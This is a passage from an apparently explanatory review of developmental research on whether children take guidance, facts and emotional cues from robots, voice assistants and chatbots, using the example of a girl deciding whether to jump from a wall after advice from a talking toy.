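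The robot sometimes asked the children to lift a cloth covering a picture, and some of them looked at their parents before doing it, which comes closer to looking for guidance. None of the children with the woman did this. Checking with a parent first gives a child some protection against a bad request from a robot, if the parent is there and notices.

It is unclear why the robot prompted so many looks. The children may have had less confidence in it, or the conversation may just have been more awkward. The woman could not fully suppress the small nods and sounds people make when listening, and the robot was slower to reply. If awkwardness was the main cause, children might check with their parents less when a companion talks more fluently, even if its advice is no better.

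A later experiment reduced some of these differences. In *The influence of individual characteristics on children's learning with a social robot*, published in 2026, Langer, Wilson and colleagues had 32 American children aged five to seven each put together two tangrams (pictures made from flat coloured shapes), one with a robot instructor and one with a human. The human had trained to use only the robot's phrases and gestures, and to show about as much emotion as it did. Parents waited outside, and a research assistant sat in the corner doing paperwork.

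The children looked at the assistant 0.81 times a minute with the robot and 0.06 with the human instructor. They had only just met the assistant, so it seems that a child puzzled by a robot will check with almost any adult available. Langer and colleagues suggest that the robot's novelty was partly responsible. The steady rate of looking in the German study is some evidence that novelty isn't the whole explanation, though four sessions may be too few for a robot to become familiar.

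When asked which instructor they would choose for another game, 93% of the children picked the robot, and they rated the two about equally on trust to help with the puzzle. Their looks therefore did not mean that they disliked or distrusted the robot. The researchers had also hidden one of the pieces so that the children had to ask the instructor where it was, and the children were evidently willing to ask a robot for this fact even though they looked to a person for something else.

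The children in these two studies may have been looking for guidance on how to treat the robot itself. In some social referencing experiments, a toy robot is the strange object, and babies use an adult's reaction to decide whether to approach it. If the children were doing much the same, their looks show that they were unsure about the robot, but are little evidence of whether they would consult it when unsure about something else.

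A child who has slept beside the same talking toy for a year is unlikely to find it strange, and may also be alone with it. An adult stayed within sight in both experiments, so neither can show whether a child would turn to the toy for guidance when no one else is there.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown a child a machine's fear or joy about an object or drop of uncertain safety and then recorded what the child chose to do. Flatebø and colleagues reviewed 29 studies and sorted most of them into four topics: whether children see robots as alive, how they understand robots' actions, whether they imitate them, and how they converse with them. The other three covered reading, coding, and children's own play and emotions. The review includes only children under three and research up to May 2023, so a later or lesser-known test may exist. The closest work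 with older children involves games. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025), children kept or changed their choice of ball to suit a robot's happy or sad display, but the choice involved no danger and they may only have wanted to please the robot.

Researchers could fill the gap by adapting the filmed-actor experiment that Rutkowska and colleagues describe, with a robot in the actor's place. The robot would turn to one of two unfamiliar objects and show fear, pleasure or neutral interest through its face and voice, without telling the baby what to do. The baby would then receive both objects. If she avoided only the object the robot had shown fear toward, she would have connected the fear to that object. If she avoided both, the robot might just have upset her.

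Other babies would need to see a person give the same reactions, so that researchers could compare the size of the effect. Some should also watch the robot respond to an adult first, since that made babies more likely to follow its gaze in the 2010 study. Parents would have to face away or wear dark glasses so that babies couldn't take cues from them instead.

To test whether the baby treats the robot's reaction as information, researchers could add a condition in which the robot's eyes are covered before it reacts. Meltzoff and colleagues note that babies of 12 to 18 months follow a person's turning head but tend not to if the person is blindfolded. A baby who thought the robot was telling her about the object should therefore take less notice of a robot with its eyes covered, while one who had merely caught the emotion it displayed would probably still hesitate.

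Researchers could study responses to danger by replacing the mother in the New York slope experiments with the robot, which would encourage the child, discourage the child or stay neutral. If toddlers used its signals as they used their mothers', those signals would matter most on borderline slopes. If its cheerfulness just excited them, they might also attempt slopes they would normally refuse.

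A seven-year-old could do something similar on a low balance beam over thick mats. Before she stepped on, the researchers would ask how likely she thought she was to fall, which would separate her risk judgment from her risk-taking. They would also need to run the test both with an adult in view and with the adult watching from behind a screen. Children with an adult in view might look at the adult and ignore the robot, and the researchers would then learn little about a child who has only the toy for guidance.

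## When do children believe what a machine tells them?

A talking toy can also influence the girl on the wall by making a claim. If it says "The grass is soft there," she may act on that whatever the toy's tone. Much depends on what she thinks of the toy as an informant, meaning a person or machine that gives a child information. Children believe some informants over others, such as those that were right before, a tendency psychologists call selective trust. They have tested it with robots, voice assistants such as Alexa and, more recently, chatbots. In most of these experiments, the machine names objects or states facts, and nothing bad happens to a child who believes a wrong answer.

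### How the experiment works

*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic selective trust experiment. A child watches two people name objects she already knows. One gets every name right and the other gets them all wrong, for example by calling a cup a ball. The two then give different names for an object she has never seen. From about age four, children tend to accept the name given by the person who was right before. They have no way to check the new name, so they must be relying on each person's record.

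Stower, Kappas and Sommer replaced one of the people with a robot and tested 111 children aged three to six. For some children both informants named the familiar objects correctly, while for others only the human or only the robot did. For each new object, the child then chose which informant to ask for its name, heard both informants name it, and chose which one to believe (Dolan, 2024, *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*).

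When only one informant had been accurate, the children preferred that one on both questions. When both had been accurate, they tended to prefer the robot. They also tended to choose the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret to. They were more likely to think that an unreliable human had made mistakes on purpose than that an unreliable robot had.

The children's tendency to choose the robot is weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because a child who thinks both informants know the answer still has to pick one and may pick the one that looks more fun. The children also watched the videos at home with a parent's help, and a robot on a screen may have been a novelty.

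### What happens after a mistake

Other researchers have given each child only one informant, so the child can accept or reject what it says without comparing it with another. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five this way. The informant was a Nao robot in half the conditions and a woman who matched her movements to the robot's in the other half. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* adds that an experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions, so that the child would not feel pressured to agree with the informant.

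The children accepted new names from both an accurate robot and an accurate woman. When the robot and the woman had made mistakes, children younger than about four and a half were more willing to believe the woman, while older children distrusted both.

Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found a similar pattern among 180 Chinese preschoolers averaging just over four years old. Each child heard from a voice assistant, a robot or a human that was either accurate or inaccurate. The children believed the machines that had been right and distrusted those that had been wrong, but they generally kept believing humans who had made mistakes.

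At about four, then, children seem to hold errors against a machine more than against a person. This may be reasonable. A four-year-old has learned thousands of words from adults, so a few wrong names are little reason to distrust them, but most children that age have no such history with robots.

Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, tracked this loss of trust answer by answer. They played a word game over Zoom with 168 American children aged four to seven. In each of eight rounds, a child saw a strange object and three possible names. A partner in a recorded video, either the robot Nao or a young woman, suggested one name before the child chose. A bell or buzzer immediately signaled whether the child's choice was right.

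Although the children had no information about their partner's vocabulary, 62% of those with the robot and 61% of those with the woman followed the first suggestion, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The partner was right for four rounds and wrong for the next four. After one mistake, 57% to 68% of the children in each group still followed the next suggestion, but after two, no more than 43% did in any group. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no overall difference, but older children followed fewer suggestions than younger ones throughout.

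In a study by Flanagan and colleagues, a robot or a woman gave children some wrong answers. After each mistake, the speaker said "oops I made a mistake," said this and apologized, or gloated about being wrong. Children aged six and seven trusted the apologetic robot more than the apologetic woman. The researchers suggest that the children took the woman's apology for good manners and the robot's for real regret. The robot's apology was scripted and did nothing to make its next answer right. The finding needs repeating because it comes from an exploratory analysis with only 28 children in each condition. Still, it is a rare case in which a machine's emotional phrase appears to have affected whether children believed its factual claims.

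The machine's body seems to matter in some experiments and not in others. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) describes a study in which children chose between a competent robot and an incompetent human. Five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot and three-year-olds had no preference, whether the robot was humanoid or shaped like a truck. In the experiment by Goldman and colleagues, five-year-olds trusted the accurate robots, although the robots did not speak and showed little sign of having minds.

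But The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports an experiment in which young children noticed which of two faceless machines was accurate and still did not consistently believe it afterwards. The choices children were given might explain the difference. Huang's five-year-olds could have picked the truck only because the human kept getting things wrong. A child choosing between two faceless machines may not expect either to know words. A talking toy that answers questions and has a name and a character is probably closer to the humanoid robots.

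### Facts about the world and facts about people

Children learn to take different questions to different informants. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), in *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, tested whether they do this with machines. In their first study, 40 children aged four and five and 40 aged seven and eight heard a voice assistant and a friend of the experimenter answer several kinds of question, including some about the experimenter herself. The older children trusted the assistant more for facts and the friend more for personal information. Children were later better at remembering the statements they had believed.

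In a second study, 80 more children said whom they would ask for an answer, and the same division grew clearer with age. This division did not depend on whether a child's family owned a voice assistant, or on how much the child thought each informant could know. The families were mostly white and well off, so the division may be different among other children.

Children may begin to shift from people to machines for facts before they start school. In *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, four-year-olds preferred to seek information from a human, while five-year-olds increasingly preferred the technological source. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) let 30 children aged five and six choose whether to learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo speaker or a person. The children preferred to learn from the Echo but did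 not trust it more than the person.

### Why the results disagree

Nearly all these researchers found that children consider accuracy, but they disagree about whether children favour people or machines. Age is the usual explanation, though it cannot fully explain the disagreement. The Singapore results and those Huang describes suggest that three- and four-year-olds give some weight to whether an informant is human, while five-year-olds care more about whether it has been right. Dolan reports the opposite trend in the online study, where the youngest children liked the robot best and older ones moved towards the human.

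The number of informants probably explains some of the rest. When children have to choose between two informants, a slight preference looks like a firm judgment, especially if both informants are accurate. Children who meet only one informant can trust it fully without trusting anyone else less. In *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), preschoolers and schoolchildren played in person with either a human or a humanoid robot. The study found no substantial difference in how the children gained, lost and regained trust in their partner.

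The effect of culture is harder to assess. Children in Singapore and China forgave humans for mistakes that they held against machines, while American children in the word game mostly did not. But the Chinese children were about four on average and the American children about six, and the procedures differed. To separate the effect of culture from those of age and procedure, researchers would have to run the same procedure with children of the same age in several countries. Experience with machines could also change the results over time. Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, when few preschoolers could have had a real conversation with a machine.

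The type of question may be the most useful explanation for understanding AI companions. A new word means the same thing to everybody, and a machine could plausibly know its meaning. If researchers had asked the same children what their mothers were feeling, the children would probably have been less likely to believe the machines.

### Do human-like features make a robot more believable?

Companies give AI companions faces, names and friendly voices partly to make them appealing. In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) examined whether such features also affect trust. They combined 52 measurements from 20 studies of children aged 3 to 17 to estimate an overall effect. They distinguished competency trust, the belief that a robot is capable or reliable, from social trust, the belief that it will keep a promise or a secret.

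When the researchers analysed competency trust alone, they found a small advantage for human-like features (0.17 standard deviations) that could easily have been chance. When they analysed competency and social trust together, they instead found a statistically significant disadvantage for competency trust (0.26 standard deviations). They found no reliable effect on social trust in either analysis.

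The result reverses when the statistical model changes, so it is tentative at best, as the researchers acknowledge. Their "human-like" category was also very broad, covering expressive robots, human interviewers and robots that made errors. The typical study had only about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of average size, and would have needed roughly 500 children in each group to have a good chance. The researchers excluded studies in which children only watched videos, so experiments like the online one with 111 children would not have qualified.

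If the disadvantage is real, it may arise because children expect more from a robot that seems human than it can do. They may also associate different kinds of mind with different strengths. In *The Minds That Matter*, children judged a "Mind" robot intelligent and good to learn from, and a "Heart" robot kind. A companion that constantly expresses feelings could therefore win a child's affection without persuading her that it knows about risks. But many companions also answer homework questions correctly, which may lead children to see them as knowledgeable too.

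### When a machine sounds certain

People show how sure they are through their words, voices and faces, which also carry emotion. *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) tested whether a robot's apparent certainty changes how far students follow it. Forty Swedish high-school students, nearly 18 on average, each sat with a Furhat robot, a talking head with a human-looking face. They judged eight statements about electric circuits true or false, on material their courses had already covered.

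For each statement, the student chose an answer, heard the robot's answer and four arguments for it, and then gave a final answer. Nobody told the students which answers were correct. The researchers varied how sure the robot seemed on four of the statements, all of which it judged correctly.

| Robot's manner | Example of its words | Voice and face | Students who switched after disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
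| Certain | "I'm convinced that it's true" | 10% faster; direct gaze, raised eyebrows, slow nods | 94.4% |
| Neutral | "I replied that it is true" | Normal pace | 82.6% |
| Uncertain | "I'm a little unsure but I think it is true" | 10% slower, with pauses; tilted head, half-closed eyes | 71.4% |

These percentages come from only 55 disagreements, and only the difference between the certain and uncertain robots was statistically significant. The robot's words, voice and face all changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The robot was right on all four statements, so its hesitation made students less likely to accept a correct answer. The experiment did not test whether hesitation would also have made them less likely to accept a wrong one.

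On two of the easiest statements, the robot argued for the wrong answer in its neutral manner. The 40 students' first answers to these were right 45 times out of 80, and their final answers were right only 11 times. Thirty students finished with the robot's wrong answer to both. Students who had used language models more were more likely to go along with the robot, but the researchers tested many personal characteristics, and some would probably have looked important by chance. The experiment had no human tutor for comparison, and a confident teacher with bad arguments might have misled the students just as much.

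There is some evidence that a machine's errors mislead learners less often when it expresses uncertainty. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which learners often missed a chatbot's errors, but adopted fewer wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty.

Ozturk and colleagues also had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. One slider set how confident the chatbot sounded. At the low setting it began answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", and at the high setting it stated them without hedging. A separate bar showed the model's confidence in each answer, so a child could build a chatbot that sounded sure of an answer that was probably wrong. Learners aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did, though these groups had only 24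 and 15 members.

Some of the younger learners built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots worked as intended. A child who says in a survey that she trusts a chatbot may mean that it does its job, and may not have considered whether its answers are true. Ragone (2026) similarly warns that children often cannot distinguish a system that seems intelligent from one that is reliable.

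### Can children spot a chatbot's mistakes?

Children can be good at catching a machine's errors when they have something to check them against. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), 12 children aged 8 to 10 played a biology game with an AI helper. Each child read a card of facts and formed a judgment before the helper made a partly wrong suggestion, and could then accept the suggestion, question it or look for evidence. In the 11 usable sessions, five children questioned the suggestion, three looked for evidence and only one accepted it. Friendliness did not make children gullible in the four sessions where the helper talked like a friendly partner, as all four children questioned its suggestion.

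However, the game made doubt easy by giving the children the relevant facts and showing "question" on the screen as one of the choices. A talking toy just answers, without offering either. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* (2025) describes children who discussed why an AI kept making mistakes on puzzles and revised their hints to guide it. They too could check the machine, by comparing its answers with their own way of solving the puzzles.

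In *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard showed children aged 7 to 14 pairs of statements from adults, doctors or chatbots and asked which source had made an error. About halfway through data collection, younger children were identifying the error less often than older children. The errors were grammatical, so the result may reflect reading skill as much as judgment about AI.

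Many older children already know that chatbots can be wrong. *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI* (Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 and interviews with 244 teenagers. Il Sole 24 Ore's article on the project, *Generative AI, the new Google?*, reports that young people distrusted AI because they feared it would make up information. This general distrust helps only if children remember it when a particular answer is wrong, and a fluent wrong answer gives them little reason to.

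### From words to danger

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a child who trusts a machine about words will also trust it about danger. Asia Research News notes that even tool use and the location of objects have not yet been tested with the Singapore method.

In the closest study, *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 which of two sources they would rather ask about their own health, using several pairs of sources. The children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, but an ordinary grown-up over a chatbot only 60% of the time. Some explained that they knew and felt comfortable with people, and others mentioned what technology can do. The choices were hypothetical and always included a person, so they do not show what children do when only a chatbot is available, or whether they follow its answers.

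The question "Is this wall too high for me?" is partly about the wall and partly about the girl asking it. By seven or eight, the children in the voice assistant studies took factual questions to the machine and personal questions to a person who knew the answer. If the girl sees her question as personal, she may discount the toy's answer and look for her father. If she sees it as a question about heights, she may consider the toy a good source, particularly if it has just correctly told her how tall a giraffe is.

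A toy's accuracy about giraffes is poor evidence that it can judge whether a wall is safe. Its model may have learned about giraffes from thousands of texts, none of which describes the moss in the child's garden. Selective trust serves a child well when past and new answers draw on the same knowledge. Here it could mislead her, because the more often the toy has been right about other things, the more she will believe it about a wall it cannot see.

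The girl would also have trouble discovering that the toy's safety advice was bad. In the word game, a buzzer sounded after every wrong answer, and most children stopped following their partner only after two mistakes. But a dangerous jump usually ends well. If the toy says a wall is safe to jump from and the girl lands on her feet, she will count that as a correct answer, even if one jump in ten would break her ankle. If the toy warns her and she climbs down, she never learns whether the warning was needed.

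Researchers have also tested selective trust in human informants outside naming games. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) had a stranger give children aged three to six accurate or inaccurate information in a realistic situation. They recorded whether each child would leave with the stranger and how long the child hesitated first. Because a stranger can get every fact right and still be unsafe to follow, the test separates believing an informant from being safe with one. The balance-beam test could be adapted to do this for machines by having the toy give several accurate or inaccurate animal facts before it calls the beam safe or unsafe.

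## Does a machine's show of feeling change what children do?

A talking toy can imitate a father's gasp or his delighted laugh. Children respond to such displays from robots and chatbots, but that alone doesn't show that they use them to judge whether something is safe, since they may just want to please the machine.

### A robot's reaction to a bead

The experiment most like social referencing is the pilot study *Emotionally Expressive Robots*. Twenty-two children aged 6 to 11 at a school in Paris each designed a necklace with QTrobot, a remotely controlled robot 63 cm tall with a screen for a face. The child picked a coloured bead and showed it to the robot, which silently displayed happiness or sadness. The child could then put the bead on the necklace or swap it for another.

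Each child did this 12 times. In some trials the robot only smiled or frowned, in others it only moved its head and arms, and in the rest it did both. The children's choices matched its reaction in 241 of 264 trials. They kept the bead in 117 of the 132 trials in which the robot looked happy and replaced it in 124 of the 132 in which it looked sad. Their choices matched about equally often with the face alone (81 of 88 trials), the body alone (81) and both together (79). However, the scores for face or body alone were already so high that combining the two could not have raised them much.

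The researchers compared the children's choices with chance, which is a weak test for the happy trials. A child who ignored the robot would usually have kept her bead, which would have counted as a match. The sad trials are more informative. Children replaced the bead 94% of the time after a sad display and 11% of the time after a happy one, so the robot's reaction clearly influenced them.

But the robot never stayed neutral, so the study cannot show whether its happiness had any effect. The robot's sadness may explain the entire effect, so the bead game provides little evidence about whether a toy's cheerfulness would encourage a child on a wall.

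### Pleasing someone and learning from them

A child may change what she does after seeing someone's reaction for two different reasons. The first is social referencing, in which she takes the reaction as information about the thing in front of her. If the girl's father looks frightened, she learns that the wall may be dangerous, which would be useful to her even if she didn't care how he felt. She may also respond to the feeling itself, because she wants to cheer him up or avoid annoying him.

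The researchers suggest that children in the bead game may have felt empathy, conformed to what they thought the robot expected, or wanted to please a partner they liked. The game could not separate these motives because no bead was right or wrong, so a child could learn only the robot's apparent opinion from its face. The researchers did not interview the children about their reasons. The necklace was also a joint project, so some children may have thought it fair to give the robot a say.

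In the filmed-actor experiment that Rutkowska and colleagues describe, the babies were less likely to be choosing in order to please the actor, because the actor was not in the room and could not respond to them.

Researchers could run a similar check with a robot, using a choice with a right answer. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize, and a robot looks into both and shows pleasure at one. An experimenter then wheels the robot away and lets the child choose a box in private. A child who picks the box the robot reacted to happily is probably using its reaction as information, since the robot is no longer there for the child to please.

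The distinction matters for safety because the two motives call for different remedies. If the girl on the wall takes her toy's excited tone as information, she may decide that the jump is safer than it looks. Telling her that the toy can't see the wall should help. If she wants to please the toy, she may jump while still believing that she could get hurt, perhaps because it sounded disappointed when she began to climb down. Telling her that it can't see the wall might not stop her.

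### What a face adds to words

The robot in the bead game was silent. In *The effects of robot facial emotional expressions and gender on child-robot interaction*, Cameron, Millings and colleagues (2018) tested what a robot's facial expressions add when its words already convey the message.

At a museum exhibit in Britain, 59 children with an average age of seven and a half played Simon Says with Zeno, a robot boy with a flexible rubber face. After each round, Zeno told the child whether they had got it right. On the first day of the exhibit, its face also showed happiness or disappointment, and on the second day it stayed neutral.

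Zeno's facial expressions made no overall difference to how happy the children looked, how close they stood or how much they said they enjoyed the game, but boys and girls responded differently. Face-analysis software measured more happiness in the boys when Zeno's face moved (17% average intensity, compared with 4%), while the girls showed no clear difference. The girls reported enjoying the game less with the expressive robot. Cameron and colleagues suggest that the boys may have liked having a lifelike playmate of their own sex, or that the expressions may have made the girls feel shyer in front of a crowd. Only 23 girls took part, and repeating the study with a robot girl would help test the first explanation.

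Children who saw the neutral face looked at the experimenters for a median of 5.7 seconds during a game of about two and a half minutes, compared with 1.8 seconds for those who saw the expressive face. Cameron and colleagues suggest that Zeno's expressions gave the children feedback they would otherwise have sought from adults. If so, a more expressive toy could make a child less likely to check a parent's face.

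However, the children on the second day were more than two years younger on average, and younger children may look at adults more anyway. The age gap also seems to explain why children scored higher in the game on the first day, because the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age. There is no good evidence that Zeno's expressions helped anyone follow its instructions.

Research on robots may also overlook speech, the channel that matters most for talking toys. According to *Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction*, a 2026 review, robots expressed emotion through gestures or posture in 78% of studies and through a face, lights or a screen in 62%, but through speech in only about half.

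### A robot that says it is scared

A machine can express a feeling as a problem for the child to solve. In *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 100 children aged 6 to 10 played a tablet game with a talking robot called Misty. The child and the robot took turns searching separate grids for gold while avoiding bombs. Four times, the robot said that its camera had stopped working or that it didn't know which square to pick.

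Some children heard the robot ask for help, while others heard it say that it would guess. The researchers also varied the robot's show of emotion. With some children it described the problem in a neutral voice, and with others it added a line such as "This makes me so scared", with fearful eyes and an emotional tone.

Afterwards, children rated the robot as more honest and trustworthy if it had asked for help (2.72 out of 3, compared with 2.43). Its emotional language made no clear difference to trust. Children who met the emotional robot felt closer to it if it had asked for their help (2.56 compared with 2.06), and were keener to play with it again. Asking for help brought no such gain in closeness when the robot used neutral language. Displaying fear was therefore not enough to make children feel close to the robot. Flanagan and colleagues compare the robot that displayed fear without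 asking for help to a person who complains constantly but never seeks support.

Nearly half of the children whom the emotional robot asked for help comforted it at least once, for example by advising it to take a deep breath. About a quarter did so for the neutral robot, but the difference could be due to chance. Almost all of those asked by either robot gave practical help with the game. The emotional robot expressed fear about its own camera, which gave the children no information about where the bombs were. The experiment shows that a display of fear, when combined with a request, can affect a child's relationship with a robot. It does not show whether the display would make the child more careful.

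The result on trust is still relevant to danger. Children trusted the neutral robot, which admitted that it could not see and asked for help, more than one that admitted the same thing and guessed. A toy that asked the girl how high the wall was might also gain her trust, and it would get information it needed. But she might then trust its next answer more than she should.

### Fictional feelings and plain facts

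Companies often give a robot a personality and a life story in the hope that children will engage with it more. In *Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning*, Wright, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is necessary with 52 Chicago pupils aged 9 and 10. Of these, 35 had four private lessons with a robot on how to solve problems with other people, and the rest had only their usual classes. For 17 of the 35, the robot claimed to have friends and emotions and told stories about itself. For the other 18, it said it had neither and told the same stories about someone else. Its voice and movements were the same for both groups.

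Pupils in both robot groups improved on a nine-point test, from 5.7 to 7.2 with the fictional robot and from 4.7 to 6.9 with the factual one, while the control group barely changed. The researchers judged the two robot groups' gains equivalent, relative to how much each pupil could still improve. The two robot groups also did not differ in how close the pupils seemed to the robot, how much they enjoyed the lessons, or how much they revealed about themselves.

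In the last two lessons, pupils who spoke to the factual robot used more of the ideas they had learned than pupils who spoke to the fictional one. In the final lesson, an automated grader gave them 0.79 points per remark, compared with 0.47 for the other group. Wright and colleagues suggest that the fictional robot's stories may have distracted pupils. They also note that the last two lessons asked pupils to judge possible solutions to a problem, and those who thought the problem was the robot's own may have avoided criticising its ideas out of politeness.

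If this second explanation is right, the pupils were pleasing the toy at the expense of thinking clearly. A child who doesn't want to hurt a toy's feelings may find it harder to tell the toy that its suggestion is bad. The study did not test this directly, since nobody asked the pupils why they spoke as they did.

Children may also feel freer with a machine when they think it has no feelings. In *Robotic reading companions can mitigate oral reading anxiety in children* (Wright, Vegesna and colleagues, 2025), 52 children aged 8 to 11 read aloud alone, to a person and to a robot. Their voices shook more than usual with the person but not with the robot. Their heart rhythms also suggested less stress with the robot, although the skin temperature around their eyes, a third sign of anxiety, did not differ reliably. They understood the passages about equally well with both listeners.

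Of the 27 children who stated a preference, 21 preferred reading to the robot. One said it felt less like being judged because "robots don't have feelings", and another said it "couldn't be mad at me". These remarks suggest a reason for the result, but the researchers did not compare robots that displayed feelings with robots that didn't. If the children were right about their reasons, fewer might prefer a robot that sighed at every mistake.

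A child who feels less judged by a machine than by people may also tell it things she would hide from them. The girl might admit to her toy that she is scared of the wall, though she would never say so in front of her brother. The toy would then respond when no one else knew she needed advice.

### Teenagers and a chatbot that says it cares

Text chatbots show feeling mostly through their style of writing. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each person read two conversations of about 175 words between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project.

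In the relational version, the chatbot spoke as a friend who cared about the student and would always be there to listen. In the transparent version, it said that AI has no feelings and referred to what many students experience. Both versions encouraged the student to talk to the group again. The young people rated each chatbot on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational style | Transparent style |
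|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Liking | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

All the differences except the one in helpfulness were statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful. That conclusion looks too strong, because a nonsignificant difference does not show that two things are equal, and the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust. The finding on trust was also less certain than the others. The researchers report that the differences in human-likeness, liking and closeness held up after they adjusted for experience with chatbots and for mental health diagnoses, but do not list trust among them.

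Among the young people who had a view, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Another 27 did not want to chat with either. Parents were more cautious, with 53% choosing the relational style for their children and 29% the transparent one.

Parents of young people who preferred the relational style reported poorer family relationships than parents of those who preferred the transparent style. The young people who preferred the relational style also reported more stress and anxiety. Their anxiety scores averaged 51, compared with 45 for the other group, on a scale where the average is 50 and most people score between 40 and 60. Depressive symptoms did not differ clearly between the groups. An anxious teenager may find a warm reply more attractive, but the survey measured everything at once, so it cannot show whether the anxiety came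 before the preference.

The experiment tested attitudes to a written conversation, and no one had to act on the advice. The two versions differed in more than their claims about feelings. The relational chatbot called the student's decision "super brave", while the transparent one called it thoughtful. Either compliment is harmless in a conversation about speaking up in class, but calling a child brave for wanting to jump off a wall could push her towards the jump, whether or not the chatbot also claimed to care about her.

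A relational style made teenagers feel closer to a chatbot, but fictional feelings did not bring the Chicago pupils closer to a robot. The studies' designs could account for much of this difference. The teenagers read both versions and could compare them, while each pupil met only one robot. The pupils also talked in person, over two weeks, with a robot that remembered their names, which may have mattered more than what it claimed about itself. But Wright and colleagues, in the lesson study, cite an earlier experiment in which children felt less close to a robot, and trusted it less, when it disclosed that it was a machine.

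### Do children think machines feel?

Preschoolers often treat robots as living things that could be lonely or happy. According to *The robot that stayed*, a study of families who kept a retired social robot, many children know by about age seven to ten that a robot is a machine, but they may still care about its wellbeing or feel that it has a personality.

Young children also readily attribute feelings to chatbots. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 American children aged five and six make up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda that ran on a language model. Only two had used a chatbot before. The children later answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parents could do. On average, they credited Fluffo with 3.6 of five emotions and their parents with 4.9. They gave Fluffo higher scores for its senses (4.0 of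 five), although it worked from a transcript of what they said, and for its ability to know and learn things (4.4).

The children made up one story with Fluffo, one with a parent and one with both, while wearing caps that used light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. The researchers looked at a region at the front of the brain that becomes active when people think about what someone else is thinking. Children who believed most strongly that Fluffo could sense things showed more activity in this region, on the right side of the brain, when they were alone with it, and less when a parent joined in.

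One interpretation is that children who think a chatbot can see and hear work harder to understand it, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining confusing replies. But the session with both partners always came last, so the children may instead have got used to Fluffo. The brain results also come from at most 18 children. Children with more brain activity while alone with Fluffo reported feeling more scared at the end, but the researchers asked about mood only once, after all three sessions, and most children were not scared at all. The study gives researchers a reason to test whether a parent's presence changes how a child interprets a chatbot, but it does not show that a parent protects a child from a misleading signal.

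Among the children aged 6 to 10 who played with Misty, belief in the robot's thoughts and feelings generally declined with age. In *A child-robot theater afterschool program*, pupils rated robots above human babies for intelligence but below them for feelings, even after working with emotionally expressive robots.

The decline with age may not apply to every kind of machine. *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) found that children thought an AI bot could think and decide about as well as a human teacher figure but could experience less. Older children were no more sceptical than younger ones. The researchers suggest that a bot without a body may be harder to tell apart from a person than a robot or a smart speaker is.

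Children can know that something is a machine and still become attached to it. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found that children often regard a chatbot as both a friend and a machine. Children of all ages formed friendships with chatbots, and some adolescents, but no younger children, treated one as a romantic partner. Children attributed human qualities even to talking trees and cartoon cats. Most of the studies lasted only one or a few sessions, so they provide little evidence about children who talk to the same character every day for a year.

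### Does disbelief weaken the signal?

In the bead game, older children matched the robot's reactions at least as often as younger children did. If children responded to a robot's feelings only because they thought the feelings were real, older children should respond less. However, 22 children are too few to rule out that explanation.

Children can also recognise a machine's emotional display without changing their view of what it can feel. In the mining game, 96% of children who met the emotional version of Misty said it had been emotional, compared with 29% of those who met the neutral version. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when Flanagan and colleagues asked what feelings the robot could have. Children felt closer to the emotional robot that asked for help than to the one that didn't, but they were no more convinced that it could feel.

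Claims about a robot's feelings may have a stronger effect when children hear them for longer. After four lessons, pupils rated the fictional robot's capacity for feelings at 1.1 out of 3 and the factual robot's at 0.2. Even the pupils who had heard about the fictional robot's emotions for two weeks were not very convinced, but only they seemed to hold back criticism.

Disbelief in a machine's feelings should matter most when a child is trying to please it. There is little point in cheering up something that cannot be sad, and the children who read to a robot seemed relieved that it couldn't be angry with them. Disbelief should matter much less when a child is looking for information. People leave a building when a smoke alarm goes off because they believe it has detected smoke, even though they don't think it is frightened. Similarly, a child can take a toy's show of fear seriously without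 believing that the toy is afraid, as long as she thinks it has detected something.

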